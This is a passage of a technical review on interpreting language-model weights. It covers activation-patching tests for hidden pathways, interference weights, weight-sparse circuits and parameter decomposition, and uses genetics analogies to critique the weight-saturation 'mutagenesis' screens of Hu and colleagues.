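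When all neurons stayed in range, the test scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The disc example helps explain why. Limiting each neuron separately confines the state to a box, and (1, 1) lies inside the box around the disc but is not a natural state. The problem grows with the number of neurons. A disc fills 79% of its box, but a ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25%, and the planted pathways used combinations of 128 neurons.

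Projecting the activity onto nearby natural states before applying the limits should exclude many of these corners. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but the AUROC was only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on the gender task. The exact figures are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one configuration on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

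### Trained interventions and hidden pathways

An intervention trained to produce an answer tends to use whichever route produces it most easily. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on models with planted pathways that took neurons out of range. The planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of successful interventions. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, they did so in 0.2% to 7% of successful interventions for GPT-2 but 47% to 76% for Qwen.

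They also barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. It still succeeded on 12% to 26% of gender examples in GPT-2, always through planted pathways. For unrestricted DAS in GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural later activity reduced the share of successes dominated by planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. For the restricted version, at least 92% of the remaining gender successes still depended on those pathways after the penalty was added.

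A mutagenesis screen selects edits rather than training them. Hu and colleagues, for example, found Zephyr's poems among a very large number of edited outputs. Like training, selecting edits for a striking effect could favour pathways unused on normal inputs if they produce the effect more easily than normal pathways do, although nobody has measured this for weight edits.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen put the hidden pathways into these models themselves, so the experiments show only what happens when such pathways exist. The evidence from unmodified models is much more reassuring. Across about 43,000 successful standard interventions on GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% had an HPC above 1, and most categories had none. Some of these interventions added up to five times the average difference between classes, so even overshooting by that much seldom made the answer depend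 on out-of-range neurons.

Restricted DAS gave a similar result in Pythia-6.9B. With one main component of the natural variation excluded, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal extends beyond a few main directions, much as Wu and colleagues had argued.

Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B is an exception. Standard interventions produced no cases, but about 30% of restricted DAS successes on the agreement task were cases (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in another), as were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 on the gender task. In these cases, normally active neurons had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the limits themselves.

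The low rates are good evidence against hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neuron values in these models and tasks, but they provide little evidence about pathways activated by unnatural combinations of ordinary values. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those with all neurons in range.

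### Why saturated weights carry at least as much risk

Liu and Chen replaced the residual stream at one token of a short prompt, but a saturated weight acts on every token of every input, including those the model has just generated. It therefore has many more chances to push some unit past its normal range. Its effects can also reach later tokens through attention, possibly via attention sinks. A weight set to its matrix's maximum can multiply its usual contribution many times, whereas many activation patches insert values from a natural run.

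The size of the added vector still matters. A single saturated weight that adds a vector of length 1.5 to a residual stream of length 64 may not push any later unit outside its normal range. The block in the earlier example, which added a vector of length 96, is far more likely to. We should therefore worry most about unused pathways when an edit strongly changes the output. A small change may need no such pathway if two words were already almost equally likely.

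Research on faulty hardware comes closest to an HPC test on extreme weights, although it uses image networks and much larger values. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped single bits in the weights of image classifiers. In ResNet-50, faults that pushed at least one activation out of its normal range led to a wrong answer 98.1% of the time, compared with about 0.005% for faults that left all activations in range.

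Forcing activations back into range often restores the right answer. In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) limited the activations of a classifier with faulty weights and improved its accuracy by an average of 69% at a fault rate of one in 100,000. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) found that limiting only the activation functions of a transformer object detector was not enough. After they added limits to the linear layers inside attention, single faults in weights caused errors in less than about 3% of cases. HPC limits only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it would probably miss some effects of a saturated weight in attention.

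### Running the test on a saturated model

Nobody seems to have published an HPC test on a language model with edited weights. The severe squares of Llama2-7b would be a good place to start. The law questions suit the test because natural runs can be grouped by the letter the model chooses. But 21 questions are too few to estimate ranges, and the test would need several thousand similar ones. A poem or a string of nonsense has no matching group of natural answers, so the test would not work for those phenotypes without a different reference.

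A researcher could record the range of each activation in the intact model on normal inputs, set a single weight or a square block of weights to an extreme value, and measure the margin between the new answer and the original one. Running the edited model again with its activations limited to the recorded ranges would show how much of the change depended on abnormal activity. The limits should apply at every token and include the outputs of attention. Applying them to the intact model should change almost nothing, and planting a known pathway would show how much the test can detect.

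An edit to Down needs an additional precaution because it changes the residual stream directly. In layer 30 of Zephyr, this change can alter word scores with only one more layer in between. Limiting that layer's neurons would not remove the change, so the test could give an HPC near zero even for a completely unnatural one. The residual stream therefore needs limits too, which makes it necessary to check how much of the result comes from simply undoing the edit.

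A high HPC would be a strong reason not to read the phenotype as the weight's normal function, but a low HPC would be harder to interpret. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that, in six image networks, limiting activations made no difference when a corrupted parameter held a channel at the edge of its normal range on every input. A weight set to its matrix's maximum might do the same to a neuron in a language model. The neuron's value would then look ordinary on any one token, and the only abnormality would be that it didn't vary between tokens.

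## Measuring a weight's role by its effect on the training loss

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make it predict text better. So one way to find out what a weight normally does is to remove it, run the model on a large amount of ordinary text, and see which predictions get worse. This avoids extreme values and tests the weight on the kind of text the model was trained on.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic applied this idea to the connections inside a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They trained the model on English text and code.

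### A large connection that only does harm

The model's residual stream has 256 coordinates, and the model has no normalisation. An input token's direct effect on the score of a possible next token is therefore a fixed number. If token i adds the vector e_i to the stream, and the model computes the score of token j with the vector u_j, that number is

v_ij = u_j · e_i = u_j1·e_i1 + u_j2·e_i2 + … + u_j256·e_i256

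Turner and colleagues call such numbers virtual weights. They also calculated virtual weights for connections that pass through attention, and for connections to and from the 4,096 units, or "features", of a transcoder. The transcoder is a separate network that they trained to imitate the feed-forward block using units that are easier to interpret. A correction term makes up for the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model gives the same output as the original. The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of stored weights.

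There are 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million direct connections, or virtual weights, between tokens, but only about 2.1 million stored numbers determine them, so training can't set them all independently. When training gets the useful ones right, it also gives many other pairs of tokens connections that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

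Their main example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which occurs in a capitalised title in the training text. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions".

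Two measures separate a case like this from a useful connection. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the amount the weight adds to each token's score, p is the model's probability for each token, and Var_p is the variance of a when each token counts in proportion to its probability. E is the average over the text. The formula, which uses a quantity called Fisher information, approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) between the predictions with and without the weight. If a weight v adds s·v to the score of token j alone, the formula becomes

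effectiveness = ½ · v² · E[s² · p_j(1 − p_j)]

For a direct connection, s is 1 when the input token is present and 0 otherwise. A large v has little effect if p_j is always close to zero.

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. The loss at each position is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. If removing a weight raises the loss, the weight was helping. For a direct connection, the change at one position is

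change in loss = ln(1 − p_j·(1 − e^(−s·v))) + s·v·[j came next]

where the bracket is 1 if token j came next and 0 if it did not. The table applies both formulas to invented numbers, counting only positions where "IN" is the current token and assuming that "E" comes next 30% of the time.

| Connection | v | Model's probability | Effectiveness | Change in loss if the token comes next | Change if it does not | Helpfulness |
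|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "IN" → "utions" | 4 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | never happens | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| "IN" → "E" | 2 | 30% | 0.42 | +1.70 | −0.30 | +0.30 |

In the real model, the "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible capitalised endings.

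A bad connection can do little harm in the intact model because many other terms outweigh it. If a screen saturates its weight, those terms may no longer outweigh it, so a connection that normally has almost no influence can determine the output.

### How many connections help

The size of a virtual weight was often a poor guide to its helpfulness. The largest weights of a feature that responded to the ends of French words connected it to Arabic script and were useless or harmful. However, a feature that responded to Chinese text had very helpful largest weights, which connected it to Chinese characters and punctuation.

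Another feature responded to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, which made it look like a position feature. Position also affected the feature through attention, with the opposite sign, and the two contributions nearly cancelled. The feature responded specifically to line breaks because strong negative weights suppressed it on other kinds of whitespace. Enlarging just one of the position inputs would stop the contributions from cancelling and make position appear to control the feature.

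Turner and colleagues tested how many of the 331 million virtual weights the model needs by removing them in order, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on new text. The perplexities below follow from their reported loss of 3.38 nats for the intact model.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.4 |
| 45% | 0.0001 | 29.4 |
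| 70% | 0.011 | 29.7 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 31.5 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. Keeping only the most effective 1%, about as many numbers as the original model stores, made the predictions much worse.

They also measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of them lowered the loss, about 13% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so raised it. These shares don't mean much, because if all the measured effects were noise, about half of the weights with any effect would still appear helpful. The sizes of the effects are more informative. In total, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss by 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it, and just 2.4% of the sample supplied 90% of the total help. In the full model, that would be about 8 million virtual weights, which is nearly three times the number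 of stored weights and still far too many for anyone to read.

A single virtual weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others. Even for weights that clearly helped on average, the change in loss often differed in sign between batches of 16,384 tokens. One fruit-fly text of 140 tokens is therefore much too short to show whether a connection normally helps, let alone what it is for.

None of these results applies directly to stored weights. A virtual weight is a sum of products of stored numbers, and changing any one of them changes many virtual weights. For example, zeroing the seventh number in the vector for "IN" would change its direct connections to all 4,096 tokens, as well as its connections through attention and to the features. Turner and colleagues point out that no edit to the original weights corresponds to removing a single virtual weight. Their work shows that a large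 connection can be useless, but it doesn't show which stored weights the network needs.

### Removing single stored weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested stored weights one at a time. They set a weight in a feed-forward block to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and asked another language model to write a short computer-readable condition describing those tokens, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

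To check a condition, they restored the weight only where the condition held. If the condition is right, this should undo most of the increase in loss, and restoring the weight everywhere else should undo very little. They required the first to undo at least 75% of the increase and the second to undo at most 25%, and they rejected conditions that held at more than half of all positions. For the "import" condition, the figures were 100% and 0%.

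Two of their four models were weight-sparse, meaning training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to be exactly zero. The other two were dense, like almost all language models in use. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a successful condition.

| Model | Same text used to write the condition | New text | Reliable across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
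| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The Pythia row shows how easily a description can look right by accident. About one weight in eight had a condition that worked on the text it came from, but only one in 250 had a condition that also worked on other text. Hu and colleagues did not test their phenotypes this way on a large body of ordinary text, and their maps cover dense models.

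Some of the conditions found for the sparse models were very specific. In the Python model, one neuron responded to numbers, and each of its nine nonzero input weights had its own condition, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. However, the conditions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responded to any mention of a person, for example, would count as a failure. Changing the language model that wrote the conditions moved the success rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

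The limits of such conditions could partly explain the low rates for dense models. But the two story models had the same architecture and training text, and the sparse one did six times as well. This is probably because a dense model spreads each function over many weights and uses each weight for many functions.

### Small circuits that misdescribe a model

The sparse Python model comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained such models by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model's activations fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times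 smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

One circuit uses just nine weights to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block detect a quotation mark and its type. An attention head in a later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and the complete model did make that mistake. Long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to correctly predict a failure on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

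Some small circuits describe the original model less well, because a circuit can give the right answers by a method that the model doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this problem to sorting, where different algorithms produce the same sorted list.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, searched for circuits in sparse models trained on simple stories. The search succeeded even on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 parts was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 parts. The original model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit by choosing which parts to remove.

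A second task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the examples always had different genders, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used the second name as a shortcut, which the full model did not rely on, and they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% in those cases.

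Some parts also changed roles. One activation distinguished questions from statements inside a circuit but not in the intact model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although it focused on the name in the intact model.

Drori set the removed parts to zero in most of these experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, as Drori acknowledges, but those circuits would have had about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Drori blames the search method for the failures and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Sparse models are also unlikely to lead to an understanding of the best language models, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

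### Splitting matrices into learned pieces

Dense models might still contain simple parts that don't correspond to single weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but one particular combination of weight changes would remove it without affecting anything else.

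Attribution-based parameter decomposition aims to find such combinations by splitting all the weights into components that meet three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, then trains those components to reproduce the model's output without the others.

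The method recovered the known parts of several toy networks. One network compressed five inputs into two coordinates, and the method found a separate component for each input. Standard matrix factorizations could have found only two, because the matrix has two rows. But every component took up as much memory as the whole model, and the results depended heavily on guessing in advance how many components each input needed.

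Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both obstacles. They wrote each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ

Each piece multiplies U_c by the dot product of the input with V_c and adds the result to the output. For every input, a small auxiliary network gives each piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number m_c between g_c and 1, and trains the pieces so that the model's output stays the same. The lower a piece's importance, the more this step can shrink it, from not at all at 1 to complete removal at 0. The method also penalizes importance, which encourages it to use as few pieces as possible.

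Removing a random amount of each piece keeps the method from overlooking pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only removed them together could classify both as unimportant. Random removal will often take away more of one than the other and change the output, so the method has to count both as important.

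This version also worked only on toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Besides removing pieces at random, the team used an adversary that searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would change the output most.

The method used about 10,000 pieces for the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, and a typical token needed 205 of them. Making between half and four times as many pieces available hardly changed how many the method used. This suggests that the number reflects something about the model and not just the settings.

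Many pieces had recognisable roles. One in a query matrix responded to most forms of "to be", but it usually mattered only after words such as "it" or "there", because only those words produced a matching key. Removing two pieces from the Down matrices cut the probability of the correct closing bracket in "< u , v >" from 55% to 5%. The model then favoured other closing marks, so the removal had impaired its choice of mark but not its prediction that something should close. An error this specific is much better evidence of a particular function than general damage would be.

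The team also edited a piece active at the start of emoticons. They replaced its U vector with one that raises the score of "o", so that the model would complete a colon starting an emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, although LoRA training on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked an easy case. Still, they predicted the edit's effect from what they thought the piece did, whereas in the mutagenesis screen the edits came first and the interpretation followed.

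The decomposition is far from complete. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, and the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was also very vulnerable to the adversary, which changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40, a complete failure, after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think full resistance is necessary, because an adversary can add up many harmless bits of noise, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

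The analysis of "The princess lost her crown" shows why the adversary is useful. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. The table compares two sets of pieces that should explain this prediction.

| Pieces kept | Only these pieces active | Other pieces removed by random amounts | Other pieces removed by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89.5% | 96.9% | below 0.05% |
| 150 | 100% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

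The six pieces are easy to interpret. One route carries the information that a princess is female, and another predicts a pronoun after "lost". The six pieces even do better than the full model, but they explain only part of the computation because they leave out the many pieces that suppress other predictions. Drori's small circuits may have scored well for a similar reason.

### Whether a stored weight is the right unit

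In such a decomposition, a stored weight is a sum of contributions from many pieces:

w_ij = Σ_c U_c,i·V_c,j

A weight of 0.02 might be the sum of 0.30 from one rank-one piece of the matrix and −0.28 from another. The weight looks negligible, but it contributes to two separate functions. Setting it to zero would slightly damage both pieces. Setting it to 1.5 would add 1.48 at that one position, an amount unrelated to either piece. This change also has rank one, so saturating the weight in effect adds a new piece that training never produced, which reads one input coordinate and writes to one output coordinate.

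A learned piece is usually spread over far more weights. In a Down matrix of the Goodfire model, one piece can affect all 2.4 million weights. The natural units of a dense model are therefore probably directions that each involve many weights, and assigning one function to each stored weight would misdescribe the model even if the edits were small. Super weights are exceptions because they sit where a single coordinate has an unusual role, and weight-sparse models are exceptions by design.

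This evidence is not conclusive, because the pieces also depend on choices made in the method. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not sure that their penalties are the best ones, and outside toy networks nobody knows the right decomposition in advance. Their model is also about 100 times smaller than Llama2-7b. But the results for single weights in dense models support the same conclusion without relying on any decomposition.

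Even if stored weights have no separate functions, a saturation map could show which parts of a matrix matter most on ordinary text. Pruning research offers a way to check this with little compute. Turner and colleagues say their effectiveness formula descends from Optimal Brain Damage, an older method that ranks stored weights by how much removing them should raise the loss. A similar estimate for each of the 1.58 million squares of Llama2-7b would need only ordinary text and gradients, although removing the squares would be safer wherever massive activations make the estimate unreliable. If the squares with the most phenotypes also ranked high on this measure, the screen would have found places that the model depends on. If they ranked no higher than squares with equally large inputs elsewhere, the phenotypes would mainly reflect the size of the disturbance.

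## What genetics and a microprocessor study teach about such phenotypes

The screen by Hu and colleagues is based on an analogy with genetics, where screens of mutants have helped explain processes such as DNA replication. But geneticists have long known that a mutation can alter an organism in ways that reveal little about what the gene normally does, and they have tests for identifying such mutations.

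### Muller's classes of mutation

In 1932 the geneticist Hermann Muller sorted mutations by what they do to a gene's function. He told the classes apart by combining each mutation with more or fewer normal copies of the gene. The last column of the table gives a comparable edit to a weight of 0.02.

| Class | Function of the mutated gene | Effect of adding a normal copy | Comparable edit |
|---|---|---|---|
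| Amorph | None | Usually restores the normal trait | 0 |
| Hypomorph | Reduced | Usually restores the normal trait | 0.01 |
| Hypermorph | Too much of the normal function | Makes the abnormality worse | 0.04 |
| Antimorph | Works against the normal gene | Makes the abnormality milder | −0.02 |
| Neomorph | Something the normal gene doesn't do | No change | No particular value |

Setting a weight to zero resembles an amorph, while setting it to an extreme value may resemble a hypermorph, an antimorph or a neomorph. If a weight is 0.02 and the largest and smallest weights in its matrix are 1.5 and −1.5, the maximum edit multiplies its contribution by 75, like a hypermorph, and the minimum edit multiplies it by −75, like an antimorph. For a weight of −0.02, the two effects are swapped. A block of 4,096 weights normally contains both signs, so one maximum edit enlarges some contributions and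 reverses others. Either kind of change can also activate a hidden pathway later in the network and produce a new effect, like a neomorph.

Muller's test does not show which class the change belongs to here. Adding a normal copy would turn 1.5 into 1.52, or −1.5 into −1.48, and the output would hardly change. This result is expected of a neomorph, but a very strong hypermorph would also produce it. The altered text does not identify the class either, because all three classes can produce a wrong answer or a strange essay.

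### Overexpression and deletion in yeast

The closest thing in genetics to setting a weight to an extreme value is overexpression, which makes a cell produce far more of one gene's protein than usual. Sopko, Huang and colleagues (2006), in *Mapping Pathways and Phenotypes by Systematic Gene Overexpression*, built 5,280 strains of yeast, each with extra copies of a single gene that they could switch on with the sugar galactose. About 15% of the strains (769) grew slowly, and 184 of these had cells that looked abnormal under the microscope. Sopko and colleagues compared them with strains that lacked the same gene or, where yeast can't live without it, made less of its protein.

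Niu, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Mechanisms of Cell Cycle Control Revealed by a Systematic and Quantitative Overexpression*, searched 5,556 strains for delays in cell division. They then checked whether deleting the overexpressed gene also raised the proportion of cells with no bud, a sign of an early delay, or with a large bud, a sign of a later one.

| Screen and trait | Genes compared | Deletion had a similar effect | Deletion did not |
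|---|---|---|---|
| Sopko and colleagues, cell appearance | 184 | 42 (23%) | 142 (77%) |
| Niu and colleagues, cells without buds | 12 | 1 (8%) | 11 (92%) |
| Niu and colleagues, cells with large buds | 47 | 3 (6%) | 44 (94%) |

Niu and colleagues call their figures a rough estimate. They looked at one trait at a time, and a deletion with a weak effect in the same direction would count as different. Still, the phenotypes differed for most genes in both screens.

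Harm from too much of a gene also did not predict whether a yeast cell needed that gene to survive. Of the 769 genes that slowed growth in the screen by Sopko and colleagues, 18.9% were essential, compared with 18.1% of all yeast genes.

Even when overexpressing a gene produces the same phenotype as deleting it, the reason can be indirect. Of the 42 genes whose overexpression resembled deletion, 25 make proteins that form complexes with other proteins, where too much of one part can be as disruptive as too little. *Gene Overexpression* (Prelich, 2012) describes a clear case involving histones, the proteins that package DNA. Overexpressing one pair of histones disturbs chromosome separation, but overexpressing all four together does not, because this restores the balance between them. Two terms that normally cancel in a neural network could behave the same way.

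Niu and colleagues also found a gene that seems to acquire a new function when overexpressed. *SKO1* helps yeast respond to stress such as high salt. When they overexpressed it, cells stopped dividing and grew the pointed projections that yeast normally extends toward a mating partner. Deleting *SKO1* had no detectable effect on mating or division, and earlier measurements had not found its protein regulating the mating genes under normal conditions. The researchers then overexpressed it in 11 strains that each lacked one gene connected with mating, and in seven the projections no longer formed. This identified the pathway behind the phenotype, but *SKO1* does not appear to control that pathway normally. They suggest that the excess protein bound to DNA that attracts it too weakly for binding at normal protein levels.

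Prelich thinks geneticists worry too much about unnatural amounts of protein, since deleting a gene disturbs a cell too. Overexpression can also reveal functions that deletion does not. Deleting the yeast gene *WHI4* has no visible effect, probably because a similar gene, *WHI3*, can partly replace it. But overexpressing either gene stops cells at the same early stage of division. Similarly, setting a weight to an extreme value might reveal its role even when other parts of the network would compensate for its removal.

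But Prelich's view that new functions are rare goes further than the evidence. Prelich treats the 142 genes whose phenotypes did not resemble deletion as having too much of their normal function. By Prelich's own criteria, an excess of normal function should have the opposite effect to deletion, and a new function should have an unrelated effect. Sopko and colleagues counted opposite and unrelated effects together, and they describe the 142 as either overactive or showing a "novel unregulated effect", so we can't tell from their figures how common new functions are.

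Overexpression is also milder than saturation and preserves more of the original. Niu and colleagues typically raised protein levels between 5-fold and somewhat more than 15-fold, compared with 75-fold for the weight above. More importantly, extra copies of a gene still make that gene's protein, whereas saturating a block sets all 4,096 weights to the same number and erases the pattern that training produced. Multiplying the block by 10 would be a closer counterpart, because it is equivalent to adding nine copies of the block.

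Multiplying also allows a control that Prelich recommends, overexpressing a version of the protein that can't do its usual chemical work. An inactive form of the enzyme DNA ligase made yeast chromosomes unstable just as the working form did, so the enzyme's activity was not the cause. For a block of weights, the control would be to add nine shuffled copies instead of nine exact ones. If both edits had the same effect, the learned pattern would not be the cause.

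### A processor with its transistors forced on

Nobody understands yeast well enough to fully check what a genetic screen suggests. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections, so a simulation could run real games. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, one at a time and recorded whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still drew their first picture.

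| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors given elsewhere in the paper.)

The 186 transistors in the third row can't be specific to one game, although they look it. The games are programs stored outside the processor, which only carries out simple instructions such as adding two numbers. Suppose that one transistor helps to carry a digit in an addition, and that only Donkey Kong needs such a carry before its first picture. Disabling the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, although it helps to carry digits for any program. A fourth game that needed the same carry would also fail, and the transistor would no longer seem specific. Jonas and Kording call the apparent finding of game-specific transistors "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise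 to other games.

The same caution applies to the edits in Zephyr's layer 30 that spoiled three essays without changing any law answers. However, training stores what a language model knows in its weights, so some weights could be specific to a subject in a way that no transistor is specific to a game. The processor study doesn't rule this out, but it shows that a screen with only a few tasks will make some parts look specialised even in a system where none are.

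The study is also closer to saturation than its wording suggests. Jonas and Kording write of removing transistors, but according to their methods section they forced each one permanently on. Forcing on a transistor that is off throughout a game might stop the game even if the transistor does nothing useful there, while forcing on one that is always on would change nothing even if the game needs it. The counts therefore show which games are sensitive to a transistor being stuck on. To find out which transistors a game needs, Jonas and Kording would have to repeat the experiment with each one forced off.

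"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests making the processor repeat a single mathematical operation, so that a failure would point to the parts responsible for that operation. With a language model, researchers can approximate this with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

### False phenotypes in zebrafish

Geneticists have also faced interventions that affect more than their target. For years, many studied zebrafish genes with morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that stop cells from using a gene's messenger RNA. When it became easier to alter the genes themselves, the results often disagreed with those from morpholinos. *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype* cites a 2015 comparison covering more than 20 genes, in which mutants lacked about 80% of the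 phenotypes seen with morpholinos.

Some of these disagreements can arise even when the morpholino affects only its target. Stainier, Raz and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*, point out that a mutant embryo may rely on RNA from its mother, that the mutation may leave the gene partly functional, or that other genes may compensate. As a decisive test for off-target effects, they recommend injecting the morpholino into fish that already lack the gene or the site where the morpholino binds. Any phenotype beyond that of the mutant is then off-target.

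The result of this test is known in advance for a saturated weight, because setting the weight to zero and then to 1.5 produces exactly the same model as setting it directly to 1.5. The phenotype is the same with or without the original weight, so anything beyond the effect of zeroing counts as off-target. Nearly every phenotype in the mutagenesis screen would be off-target by this standard.

This standard is strict because geneticists designed it for molecules meant to remove a function. Overexpression in yeast would fail it too, because the extra copies can act without the original gene. But those copies carry the gene's own sequence, whereas the value 1.5 comes from a different weight in the matrix. Multiplying a weight by ten passes the test, because a weight of zero stays at zero.

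### Five checks for a weight edit

The table adapts the geneticists' checks to weights and matches each with the claim it can support.

| Check | Experiment on a weight or block | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Graded series | Multiply by 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 2, 5 and so on, up to the extreme value | Sensitivity near the normal value |
| Comparison with removal | Replace the contribution with a fitted constant | Need |
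| Rescue | Remove the contribution, then restore one later activation | Function |
| Matched random edits | Change the matrix's output equally strongly from other places | Location |
| Many inputs | Predict which texts the removal will affect, then test new ones | Function |

A graded series matters because a large dose can reverse an effect. *Navigating the transcriptional roadmap regulating plant secondary cell wall deposition* describes a plant gene, *SND2*, that thickened the cell walls of fibres in one overexpression study and thinned them in another, where its activity was far higher. A researcher who had seen only the second study would have concluded that the gene restricts wall growth. Many responses simply increase with the dose, as in *A genome‐scale yeast library with inducible expression of individual genes*, where 987 of 5,671 strains grew less well when a hormone switched on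 the extra gene activity. For weights, the series should also continue past zero to values of the opposite sign, which have no equivalent in protein levels.

The main test Prelich recommends is to compare the effects of overexpressing a gene with those of removing it, and opposite effects are the easiest to interpret. Overexpressing the gene *eyeless* makes fruit flies grow eye tissue on their wings and legs, while deleting it prevents eyes from forming. These results are strong evidence that the gene promotes eye development. Opposite effects mean much less for a weight, because slightly raising it and slightly lowering it almost always move the output in opposite directions, whatever the weight is for. It is more useful to measure how much removing the weight harms predictions, and on which texts. The results show that a particular task depends on the weight only if removal harms that task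 more than others.

Rescue can show which route an effect takes. If restoring one later activation repairs the damage from removing a weight, as restoring the massive activation partly did for a super weight, the weight probably works through that activation. Rescuing a *saturated* model is less informative about function because, like the experiments on *SKO1*, it would identify the route that produces the phenotype, which the intact model may not use. Restoring the entire residual stream after the edited layer, at every token, always restores the original output, so a rescue is informative only if the restored part is small. Stainier and colleagues ask for a control in which the rescuing RNA makes no working protein. The counterpart in a network would be to insert the value that the same activation takes on an unrelated text.

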